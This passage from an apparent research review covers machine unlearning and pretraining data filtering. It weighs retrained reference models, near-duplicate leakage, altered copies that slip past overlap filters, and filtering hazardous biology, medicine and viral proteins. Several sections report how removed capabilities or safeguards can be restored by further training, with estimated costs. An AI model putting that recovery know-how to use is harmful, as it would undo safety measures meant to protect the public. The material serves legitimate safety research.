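| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, 7B model | 55% | 7.4% |
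| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, 35B model | 30% | 0% |
| Influence of one document on different questions | Mostly unrelated | Usually similar for questions of the same type |

Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others. Many showed how to calculate a slope, with a formula or computer code. Individual documents had less influence, on average, on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. The models seem to rely on specific documents for a fact but learn a procedure from many documents that use it.

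Within the rankings, however, influence was more spread out for facts than for mathematics, perhaps because a model has to encounter a fact several times to learn it. So each fact doesn't necessarily depend on just a few documents. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical answers could depend on rare documents outside it, though they consider this unlikely.

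More recently, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) changed the training data directly. In *Train Once, Answer All*, they ran ten experiments within a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared it with a nearly identical model trained without them. In one experiment, they replaced 0.09% of the training data with 500,000 synthetic school-mathematics problems. The model then solved 40% of new six-step problems, against 5% for the comparison model. It also did slightly better on 12-step problems (6.4% against 2.6%), although no training problem needed more than ten steps. This capability is derived, like the one in the case of the copied mathematical solutions. The whole set of problems produced it, and presumably no single problem mattered much.

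### Accuracy and the number of sources

For facts, the obvious measure is the number of documents that contain them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both, and over 55% when around 10,000 did.

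People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about obscure facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters after deleting every document they had counted for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model had also got most of those wrong.

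The counts are rough. Of 300 documents the researchers checked by hand, only 33% had enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had some of it. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by training models of up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia, with every mention of a person, place or thing labelled, including pronouns and nicknames. The number of passages mentioning both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than mentions of either one alone or Wikipedia page views.

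Even these better counts left a lot unexplained. From one saved version to the next, the model learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times and lost others that had appeared more than a thousand times. It did better on common facts when the text named both entities, so it may learn less from a passage about "the 47th president" than from one that gives his name. *LMEnt* therefore suggests that documents containing the same fact contribute unequally to the model's knowledge of it.

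*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studies models that continue training on updated facts after their main training. How often an entity appeared was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned or kept the new facts about it. Models barely learned the new facts about rare entities. They learned the new facts about frequent entities but later partly forgot them.

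### A toy calculation

Suppose each document that contains a fact has a 0.3 chance of teaching it to the model, independently of all the others. With n documents, the model fails to learn the fact only if every one of them fails to teach it, so the chance that it knows the fact is

1 − 0.7ⁿ

Deleting one document lowers this by 0.3 · 0.7ⁿ⁻¹.

| Documents with the fact | Chance of knowing it | After deleting one | Drop |
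| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.9992 | 0.9989 | 0.0003 |

Deleting one source removes the fact completely if it is the only source, but has almost no effect if there are twenty. An operator would then have to delete nineteen to bring the chance that the fact remains below one half.

The drops for single documents also don't add up to the effect of deleting them all. With twenty sources, the drops are about 0.0003 each and sum to about 0.007, but deleting all twenty together lowers the chance by 0.9992. Virology papers may therefore contribute a lot as a group even if each one has a score near zero.

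The assumption that the documents act independently is wrong, and the BLOOM results show roughly how wrong. If ten documents give a 25% chance of a correct answer, the formula implies that each has about a 2.8% chance of teaching the fact. Ten thousand documents would then make a correct answer practically certain, but BLOOM was right only a little over half the time. Part of the gap comes from documents that mention both names without containing the fact. Documents are also copied from one another, and a fact that is hard for a model to learn from one is probably hard to learn from the next.

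The point about deletion still holds after this correction. BLOOM's accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If the rise was steady, removing one of 20 documents would lower accuracy by about 0.2 points on average. That is more than the toy formula gives, but still very little.

### What controlled exposure adds

The toy example also assumes that the first document has the same chance as any other. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this by randomly choosing how many copies of a text a model would train on. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data between 0 and 256 times, and trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Because the number of copies was random, texts with more copies were not systematically easier than texts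 with fewer.

A single copy of a text left very little trace in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The best of several *membership inference* tests, which are used to infer whether a text was in a model's training data, ranked a text seen once above an unseen one only 55% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of text. Guessing would get 50%. With 16 copies this rose to between 81% and 94%, and with 64 it was nearly 100%. So the first exposure may do almost nothing by itself, while later ones build on it. Near the point where additional copies start to have a large effect, removing one could matter more than the toy formula implies.

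The same number of copies also had less effect in the larger training set. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model hadn't memorized them, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than if they had been spread throughout. A document's contribution therefore depends on how many other documents repeat it, how much else the model trained on, and when the model trained on it.

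How many exposures a model needs depends heavily on the test. With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset filled in a missing personal detail with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt included most of the other details, but accuracy was much lower when the prompt included only the person's name.

Bordt and Pawelczyk used a harder test, asking a model direct questions about four texts that described invented people and things. Another AI model wrote 10,000 paraphrases of each text. Every 1,000 training steps, a control program measured how well the model being trained knew the facts and adjusted how many paraphrases to add, aiming for a slow, steady rise in knowledge. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The paraphrases of each text made up about 0.003% of the training data, or roughly 6.5 million tokens. If a paraphrase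 was 500 tokens long, that would be 13,000 exposures per text.

This figure is not a minimum, because the program was deliberately holding the model's knowledge down to a target, and the researchers suspect that the paraphrases were less informative than natural text. Still, the gap between 16 and several thousand is large enough to suggest that completing a familiar passage takes far less exposure than answering a question about it. Varied wording may help a model answer questions. When Wei and colleagues replaced exact copies with paraphrases, the larger model got better at recalling details from a name alone, at least for the biographies with the most copies. A literature that explains the same mechanism in thousands of ways is probably good training for this kind of recall.

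### The phone number, the virus and the cases between

If the choir's page is the only source of the secretary's number, removing the page's influence removes the number too. But a large model that trained on the page only once may never have learned the number, in which case the page's score is zero. It is more worrying if the choir prints the number in the footer of forty web pages, because a request that lists only the contact page would leave thirty-nine copies in the retain set.

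A single virology paper probably scores near zero for how the virus enters cells, but it might score high for its acknowledgements or an unusual table. Wei and colleagues found that a model could memorize one detail of a biography and miss another, so the same document can contain both example-specific memorization and broadly supported knowledge. An unlearning method that tries to erase the whole paper risks removing too much, a problem that also appears in tests of such methods.

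A forget set might list one version of an article while a lightly edited near-duplicate stays in the retain set. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that a retrained model can sometimes still complete a deleted passage, partly because of such near-duplicates. Whoever draws up the forget set has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as the same.

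Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize passages from popular books more easily, because other texts discuss those books more. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller models and only a slight one in the larger models. But they had first removed documents that matched the inserted passages, so the experiment measured the effect of discussion but not of extra copies. In an ordinary corpus, reviews and study guides quote a famous book's best-known lines many times. A model trained without the book could probably still recite its opening sentence, but perhaps not a paragraph from the middle that nobody quotes.

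Facts with only a few sources are the hardest to classify. Suppose one laboratory reports a mutation that widens a virus's range of hosts, and three review articles repeat the finding. In the toy example, a model trained on all four sources has a 76% chance of having learned this fact, and a reference model retrained without the original report has a 66% chance. The laboratory's publisher could therefore get perfect data removal, and the retrained model would probably still have learned about the mutation. A developer who wanted to remove the fact because it is dangerous would have to find all four documents.

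## What a model retrained without a text can still produce

The retrained reference usually exists only as a definition, because retraining is too expensive. But at smaller scales, several groups have built and tested such models or close equivalents. These models completed some deleted passages word for word, correctly answered questions about people missing from their training data, and drew cartoon characters that their developers had tried to keep out.

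### Deleted passages that the new model completes

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test. It worked as follows:

1. They trained four language models from scratch, with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of educational web text.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when its most likely continuation matched the next 25 tokens exactly. The smallest model did this for 76,648 documents and the largest for 175,813.
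3. They deleted these 50-token sequences from the training data.
4. They trained new models from scratch on the remaining data and repeated the test.

The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word, and the share was similar at every model size.

The result depends on how step 3 defines a copy. The 40% comes from an exact filter, which deletes a passage only if all 50 tokens match, so a copy that differs by one comma stays in the data. Liu and colleagues also tried stricter filters, which delete any 50-token stretch that shares a run of 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with a memorized sequence. With the 5-token filter, the new models completed only about 1% of the deleted sequences.

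The strictest filter, which matched runs of five tokens, also deleted a lot of unrelated text, because many of those runs are ordinary phrases like "at the end of the". It removed 31% of the training data, or roughly ten billion tokens, to get rid of sequences that total less than nine million tokens. The ten-token filter removed about 1.6% of the data, and the exact filter about 0.05%.

Liu and colleagues tested only sequences that the first model could already reproduce verbatim, and models reproduce repetitive text most easily. The choir's contact page would probably not be among those sequences. The 40% is therefore not the chance that a model retrained without an ordinary document can still produce it.

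### Where the completions come from

Many of the surviving sequences are standard text with a few words changed. One, from a genealogy website, is a question about where "the Irish McSweeney family" came from and what its crest looks like. The site uses the same wording for other surnames, so a model trained without the McSweeney page can learn it from those pages and take the surname from the prompt. Other examples include study-guide citations, pages on the phases of the moon, and a standard definition of dyslexia.

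Liu and colleagues picked some of the surviving sequences at random and searched the original training data for similar text. They found near-duplicates of every one, all of which the filter had missed.

As the filter got stricter, simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, made up more of the surviving sequences. The researchers checked this by giving the sequences to two models trained on different data and asking a third model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge whether each sequence continued a pattern. All three checks supported the finding.

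The experiments showed no case of a model producing a distinctive passage without similar text or an obvious pattern to work from. So if a model recites a long and unusual passage, it very probably trained on that passage or a close variant, though not necessarily on the complaining publisher's copy. This evidence covers models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and much larger models may be better at filling gaps.

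### Training on altered copies

Near-duplicates occur by accident, but someone could also make them on purpose. Liu and colleagues took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each, including part of a newspaper article on the sprinter Noah Lyles, that existing models were very unlikely to have trained on. They made up to 2,000 altered copies of each text and fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on them. They altered the copies in three ways:

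- **Chunks.** Each copy keeps one stretch of the text and replaces the rest with random tokens. This mostly failed with stretches of 25 tokens, and only some models succeeded with stretches of 100.
- **Dropouts.** Each copy replaces tokens at different positions with random ones. Even the smallest model could complete a text word for word after training on copies with about half the tokens replaced.
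- **Case flips.** Each copy switches random letters between upper and lower case. "Choir" and "cHOiR" look alike to a person, but a language model receives them as different tokens. This generally worked too.

A model can learn a whole text from copies with dropped tokens, without ever training on a long unbroken piece of it, because tokens missing from one copy are present in others. Larger models reproduced the text more often than smaller ones trained on the same copies.

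A filter that looks for shared runs of tokens could miss these copies. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of GPT-4 checked for overlap between test questions and training data by looking for shared runs of 50 characters, and the developers of Llama 3 looked for shared runs of eight tokens. Text with every second token replaced would pass both checks.

Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated the basic finding in one of the ten experiments they ran within a single training run. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none had appeared verbatim in its training data. They added about 1.1 billion tokens of modified text to the training data instead of deleting text and retraining, so this figure isn't comparable with the 40%. Their result is closer to the experiment with altered copies, which it extends from a short round of fine-tuning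 to a model's main training.

### Correct answers about invented authors

Reciting a passage is a narrow test, since a model can lose the wording but keep the facts. TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark, tests knowledge of facts with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. According to *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), GPT-4 wrote the biographies, so the facts cannot have been in a model's earlier training data. Researchers fine-tune one model on all the authors and another on all except those in the forget set. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) lists forget sets of 2, 10 or 20 authors. The second model is the retrained reference, although researchers redo only the fine-tuning, not the main training.

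The reference model might be expected to get every question about these authors wrong, since nobody else has written about them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 authors removed in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*. The researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply revealed specific facts that nobody could guess from the question. They also had GPT-4o write five indirect versions of each question that left out the author's name.

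| Model | Direct questions where the reply reveals the fact | Indirect questions where the reply reveals the fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on all 200 authors | 98.25% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuned without the 20 authors | 23.75% | 3.6% |

The reference model produced the supposedly removed fact on 95 of the 400 direct questions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to similarities between the removed authors and the remaining ones. All the biographies come from the same generator and have a similar structure, so a model trained on 180 of them probably learns what the other 20 are likely to contain.

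Some of the answers also need no knowledge of the author. When asked how Baku had inspired one author, the reference model cited the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere, which was close to the correct answer. Llama could have learned about Baku from its main training. For another author, the reference model correctly answered that nobody had adapted his books for the screen, which is true of most authors. Kim and colleagues count both answers as leaks, so the 23.75% probably includes a fair number of good guesses. An answer that an author known for inspirational romance had occasionally written historical fiction is harder to explain as a guess, though still plausible as one.

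A question about "a notable Azerbaijani fiction writer" could refer to many people, and even the model trained on all 200 authors usually answered about somebody else. The lower rate on indirect questions therefore doesn't mean these facts are safer.

### Mickey Mouse from openly licensed pictures

Image generators raise the same problem with characters. For *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained a family of image generators on about 70 million pictures from Flickr, all under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on certain conditions. Few of the pictures had useful captions, so they used another AI model, BLIP-2, to write new ones.

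CommonCanvas resembles what a company might get by retraining a model without the data it had no licence to use, though it is not the retrained reference of any particular model. When asked for Elsa from *Frozen*, the earlier generator Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognizable Elsa, but the small CommonCanvas model did not. The supplement to *CommonCanvas* (2024) describes the models as "not perfect" but better at avoiding such content.

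Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) later tested a larger model from the same family, CommonCanvas-XL-C, in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. With prompts as simple as "Spider Man", they got recognizable pictures of Mickey Mouse, Spider-Man, SpongeBob, Darth Vader and Iron Man. They report a separate random seed and guidance setting (which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt) for almost every picture, so the results show that the model can draw these characters, but not how often it would.

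Alkhatib and colleagues describe the training data as free of copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man, yet the model generated pictures of these characters. Beside those pictures they print examples from the dataset labelled with the same names, and they suggest that the model generalized from openly licensed pictures with some of the characters' features. This is the most likely explanation. A photographer can put a Creative Commons licence on a picture of someone in a Spider-Man costume, but the licence covers the photographer's rights and not the character. The case is therefore similar to the near-duplicates in text, because the data still contained pictures that resembled the characters.

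The model may also have used information from outside the picture collection. In models of this type, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide the drawing. The 2024 models follow the design of Stable Diffusion 2, whose encoder learned from captioned web images. Such an encoder could already connect the name "Mickey Mouse" with round black ears. *Opt-In Art* (2024), a project to build an image generator without any knowledge of art, avoided this by using an encoder trained only on text.

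### One output, two verdicts

Suppose a publisher has an article removed from a model's training data, the developer retrains from scratch, and the new model still completes the article's first paragraph. The paragraph must come from other data or from a predictable pattern. Retraining has satisfied a request for data removal, because the new model is itself the retrained reference, but not a request that the paragraph never appear. Bogen and colleagues make the general point that removing training data does not guarantee that a model stops producing similar output.

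In the TOFU results, retraining without the 20 authors' biographies lowered the rate of revealing replies to direct questions from 98.25% to 23.75%. That drop of 74.5 percentage points measures what the biographies contributed. An unlearning method meant to remove data should also end up near 23.75%, while one meant to keep the facts out of every reply should get as close to zero as possible.

Kim and colleagues built a corrector for the second aim. It checks draft replies and rewrites any that reveal a listed fact. It lowered the rate to 2.25% on direct questions, far below the reference, but only to 4.8% on indirect questions, slightly above the reference. This is output suppression, because the underlying model's parameters stay the same.

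TOFU's usual scoring would penalize a method for very low rates. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* uses the benchmark's "forget quality" score, which compares how strongly the unlearned model and the reference model each prefer correct answers to altered, incorrect ones. The score falls if the two models differ, even when the unlearned model does worse on the forgotten authors. *Forget What Comes Next* instead measures how many of the correct answer's words appear in the model's reply. If lower is always better on that measure, a perfect score is lower than the reference model would get.

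For the choir secretary's number, the two requests differ only in that a model retrained without the text could still guess the number. If someone already knows all but seven digits, the chance of guessing the rest correctly is one in ten million.

### Drawing the forget set

Every result so far depends on what the forget set includes. Here is how the choice might play out for a published virology paper:

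| Forget set | What stays in the training data | What the retrained reference can probably still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copies of the paper | Preprints, lightly edited versions, quotations | Complete some passages and explain the findings |
| All versions, excerpts and close paraphrases | Other papers and textbooks with the same facts | Complete stock phrases and explain most of the findings |
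| Everything on the subject | General biology | Perhaps work out part of the subject from general principles |

The bottom row amounts to filtering out a whole topic, which requires a different kind of experiment. The top two rows have no obvious boundary between them. Liu and colleagues found no length of shared text that worked as a general definition of a copy. A threshold of fifty tokens missed many near-duplicates, while a threshold of five deleted nearly a third of the data and still missed some sequences. Their altered copies show that shared runs of tokens can be the wrong measure at any length, because two texts can share almost no such runs and still have the same content.

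Characters are even harder to remove, and Bogen and colleagues use Spider-Man as an example. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of him and still leave photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might work, but would also remove much that nobody objected to. They conclude that anyone who uses retraining as the standard has to make difficult and perhaps arbitrary choices about where to stop removing data. Kim and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Harry Potter, since a request to forget him might cover only his name or also his family and friends.

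Even a clear rule is hard to apply to millions of pictures. *Opt-In Art* started from a dataset that was supposed to contain only photographs. In a sample of 10,000 pictures, people found artwork in 315, including tapestries, logos and sculptures. The researchers removed pictures with art-related words in their captions, then used an AI model to find and remove pictures that resembled art. Afterwards, 72 in 10,000 still contained artwork. At that rate, ten million pictures would include about 72,000 with artwork, which might be enough for a model to learn something about art.

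### Whether retraining is still the right standard

Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that the retrained model is an unreliable standard. They argue that if a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of SpongeBob can still draw him, there is "nothing to unlearn", yet the character's owner still has a complaint. They would define unlearning by what a model outputs.

They also cite a classifier whose accuracy on some of its training photographs fell from 84% to 33% when it was retrained without them. But when it could name a set of possible labels for each photograph, the sets missed the right label hardly more often than before retraining. The sets were designed to include the right label about 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the drawings, because an unsure classifier can keep the right label in its set by naming more labels.

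Defenders of the standard can reply that it measures only the difference the removed data made. By this reasoning, the SpongeBob pictures show only that the character's owner needs something other than data removal. Alkhatib and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that data-protection rights mostly concern the use of personal data rather than what a model outputs. They want a separate line of work on outputs.

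The defence works well for the invented authors. The reference model's correct answers come from general knowledge, patterns in the other biographies, or luck, none of which depends on the removed biographies.

Comparing a model with one retrained without a text works less well for altered copies. Suppose a company trains a model on 2,000 scrambled versions of a newspaper article but never on the article itself. A forget set of exact copies would be empty, so the retrained reference would be trained on the same data as the existing model. The comparison would therefore show no influence from the article, although nobody could have made the scrambled versions without the whole article. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to definitions of membership that ignore what went into making the training data. If the forget set instead includes everything derived from the article, the reference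 is trained without the scrambled versions, and the comparison gives the right answer again. However, a developer can rarely trace where each document in a web-scale corpus came from.

Ordinary duplicates cause a similar problem, since each copy can hide the influence of the others unless the forget set includes them all.

Retraining must also cover every part of the system that could have learned from the removed data. If a company retrains the image-generating part of CommonCanvas without Mickey Mouse but keeps an encoder that was trained on pictures of him, the result is not a full reference for a system trained without him. The same problem arises in TOFU-style tests on real people, where a model fine-tuned without someone's biography may already have learned about that person in its main training.

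## What happens when a whole topic is filtered out before training

A developer who wants a model that cannot explain how a virus enters cells could use *data filtering*, which means removing documents or words on the whole subject from the corpus before training. The resulting model is the retrained reference for a forget set that covers the entire topic. Filtering experiments therefore show what data removal achieves when the forget set is about as broad as the unwanted capability.

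A filtered model may start out without the knowledge, but anyone who has its parameters can train it further. Researchers therefore also measure how much further training a model needs to regain knowledge or a skill that it should lack. This measurement matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters.

### A language model without the biology of weapons

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data and the others on filtered versions.

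To build the filter, another AI model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology collected for the WMDP benchmark. The strong filter deleted every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a classifier, which restored about half of them. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

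The effect of filtering was hard to measure because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, and the unfiltered model only reached about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered model on the 868 remaining questions and at chance on the second test. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense didn't fall, even though the strong filter must have deleted plenty of harmless text.

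Next, the researchers trained the models further on the hazardous documents themselves. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add to a finished model. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid some of those safeguards but didn't raise the filtered models' scores at all.

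The filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to draw an answer from a paper. A chatbot with a search tool could therefore look up what had been filtered out, although the researchers point out that a person with the same tool wouldn't need the chatbot much. They add that a company that keeps its model's parameters private could use this weakness to its advantage by connecting the filtered model to a database of dual-use research for trusted users only.

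Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal signals on hazardous text, made the filtered models fail these questions even when given the abstract. None of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

### Filtering single words

Deleting whole documents can also remove useful text, because a document may contain only a few sentences on the unwanted topic. If those sentences are left in, they can be enough to teach a model the topic. GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted French.

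Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that works on single tokens, on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the subject closest to it. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in each document, and the researchers handled these tokens in one of two ways. In *loss masking*, the model still receives the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model doesn't receive it.

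For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. It also had a much larger effect than document filtering on the biggest models. Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match it. To match the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical tokens, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation that the filtered model had used. With document filtering, it would need about one thirtieth.

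That figure of 7,000 describes how inefficiently a filtered model learns medicine from the remaining data. The amount of training on medical text needed to recover the knowledge is a separate measure, and it turned out to be far lower. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. The token-filtered models often answered open-ended questions with fluent nonsense, such as "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

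The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text. After some training to refuse health questions, the model with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more text. An aggressive filter catches nearly all the medical text, and a large model can still learn other subjects from what remains, though it performs somewhat worse on them.

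The classifier also detects medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for whatever teaches medical ability. Some text may improve a model's medical reasoning without looking medical, and this kind of filter would miss it.

### Viral proteins

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied protein language models, which biologists use in research. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. Its predictions can help estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Viral proteins make a cleaner forget set than virology papers because databases record which organism each protein comes from.

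The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, about 4.8%.

Filtering made every model worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins but hardly changed its predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size, mainly because the filtered models improved less than the unfiltered ones. Another test measured how well predicted mutation effects correlated with laboratory measurements. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but by only 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins. Both gained about 0.23 on non-viral proteins.

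Wider filters had a larger effect, but not in proportion to the number of entries they removed. For models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had about 1.6 times the effect on viral predictions.

The effect also varied widely between viral families. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the mutation score by an average of 0.124 over 31 sets of viral measurements. The drop was only 0.018 for the influenza family, so a developer worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing on this test from deleting every viral protein in the database. For retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, the drop was 0.342. The unfiltered model also predicts retroviruses best, so it had more ability to lose there.

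Some viral ability also came back without any viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its viral mutation score rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training.

Training on the removed viral families restored nearly all of the missing capability. At 3 billion parameters, the most expensive recovery took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). That takes 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and costs $47 to $79. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding suitable data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

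### Training against a topic

In all these experiments, the model simply goes without the unwanted text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer could do better by also using some of the deleted text to push the model away from the subject. They trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, again with medicine as the stand-in. The method works as follows:

1. A classifier ranks the documents in the corpus by how medical they are.
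2. The developer removes the most medical documents until 20% of all tokens are gone.
3. The top quarter of the removed text, equal to 5% of the corpus, becomes the suppression set.
4. The model trains normally on the remaining 80%.
5. After every 50 normal steps, the training program takes one step of gradient ascent on the suppression set, which makes that medical text less likely.

Gradient ascent has a bad reputation for altering finished models because it tends to damage their general abilities. The damage was limited here, perhaps because normal training kept repairing it.

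To measure how much training each model needed to recover the removed knowledge, the researchers trained it on medical research articles until it predicted held-out articles as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared their method with filtering alone, with Rathi and Radford's token filter, and with RMU, a widely tested unlearning method applied to the filtered model after training. The results below are for the largest models. Each figure is the difference from the unfiltered model, and a higher loss means worse predictions.

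| Method | Loss on general text | Loss on biology answers | Loss on medical answers | Medical tokens needed to recover | Compared with filtering alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
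| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Before any further training, the model did worse on medical questions after RMU than after suppression. But RMU's effect disappeared after 150,000 tokens of further training, while recovery from suppression took almost fourteen times as many. A model's initial test score is therefore a poor guide to how long the deficit will last.

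Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. The optimizer, which updates a model's parameters, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to choose each step. Glarou and Jaggi usually kept separate averages for normal training and suppression. When they used the same averages for both, the damage to the model's performance on medicine looked far greater at first, but nearly all the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of further training. Sharing the averages also did enormous damage to its performance on biology.

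The advantage of combining filtering with suppression over filtering alone grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 4 times at 224 million, 13.5 times at 521 million and 20 times at 1 billion. In the smallest model, suppression also helped without filtering, but the two worked much better together. Without filtering, normal training teaches the model medicine while the suppression steps counteract that learning, and Glarou and Jaggi suspect a larger model might have enough capacity to keep the knowledge anyway.

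In the 521-million-parameter model, suppression was more resistant when it started 60% of the way through training than when it started at the beginning. With the same number of suppression steps, the later start raised the advantage from 13.5 to 16 times, but it also did more harm to biology. One possible explanation is that early in training a model hasn't developed separate features for medicine and neighbouring subjects, so suppressing one disrupts them all, and that larger models develop separate features sooner.

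The researchers tried six other ways of pushing the model away from medical text, such as training it towards random guessing on that text or towards the predictions of a much smaller model. At the smallest size, none offered as good a trade-off as plain gradient ascent. They also tried suppressing only the medical tokens within each document, which preserved more of the model's biology knowledge but made its medical knowledge easier to restore.

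The factor of 20 is for predicting medical articles, and the result for answering medical questions is weaker. In a longer round of further training, the suppressed model stayed worse at these questions than the model with filtering alone, but by the end it was no worse than the token-filtered model. The experiments used one pretraining run per model, so the exact factors could change on a repeat. The trend across the four model sizes is better evidence than the factor at any one size.

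### Beyond the retrained reference

The first row of that table is the retrained reference for a forget set of medical documents, which is a model trained without those documents. The model in the last row is harder to teach medicine than the reference. These experiments suggest that a developer who wants to remove a capability can do better than match the reference.

The standard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leads to the same conclusion. It compares recovering a capability with training a model that never had it, and a thoroughly filtered model is roughly such a model. By Glarou and Jaggi's measure, the suppressed model exceeds the standard by a factor of 20.

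For data removal, any departure from the reference model is an error, whether the model does better or worse. If a medical publisher asked a developer to remove its articles, a suppressed model that answered medical questions much worse than the reference would not satisfy the request, even though a safety team might prefer it.

The suppression steps train on the medical documents in reverse, so those documents help determine the final parameters. If the publisher's articles are in the suppression set, the developer has used them to build the model, which is what the publisher wanted to undo. The best known way to make the subject hard to recover therefore depends on the data that a removal request would take away.

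Going further than filtering doesn't always help. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the hazardous biology documents with false information, then mixed the rewritten documents into the final phase of training. They expected models with false beliefs to be harder to retrain than models with none. The false documents seemed to slow recovery slightly, but they were not convincingly better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess on multiple-choice tests, and that thousands of documents falsified separately didn't form a coherent false account.

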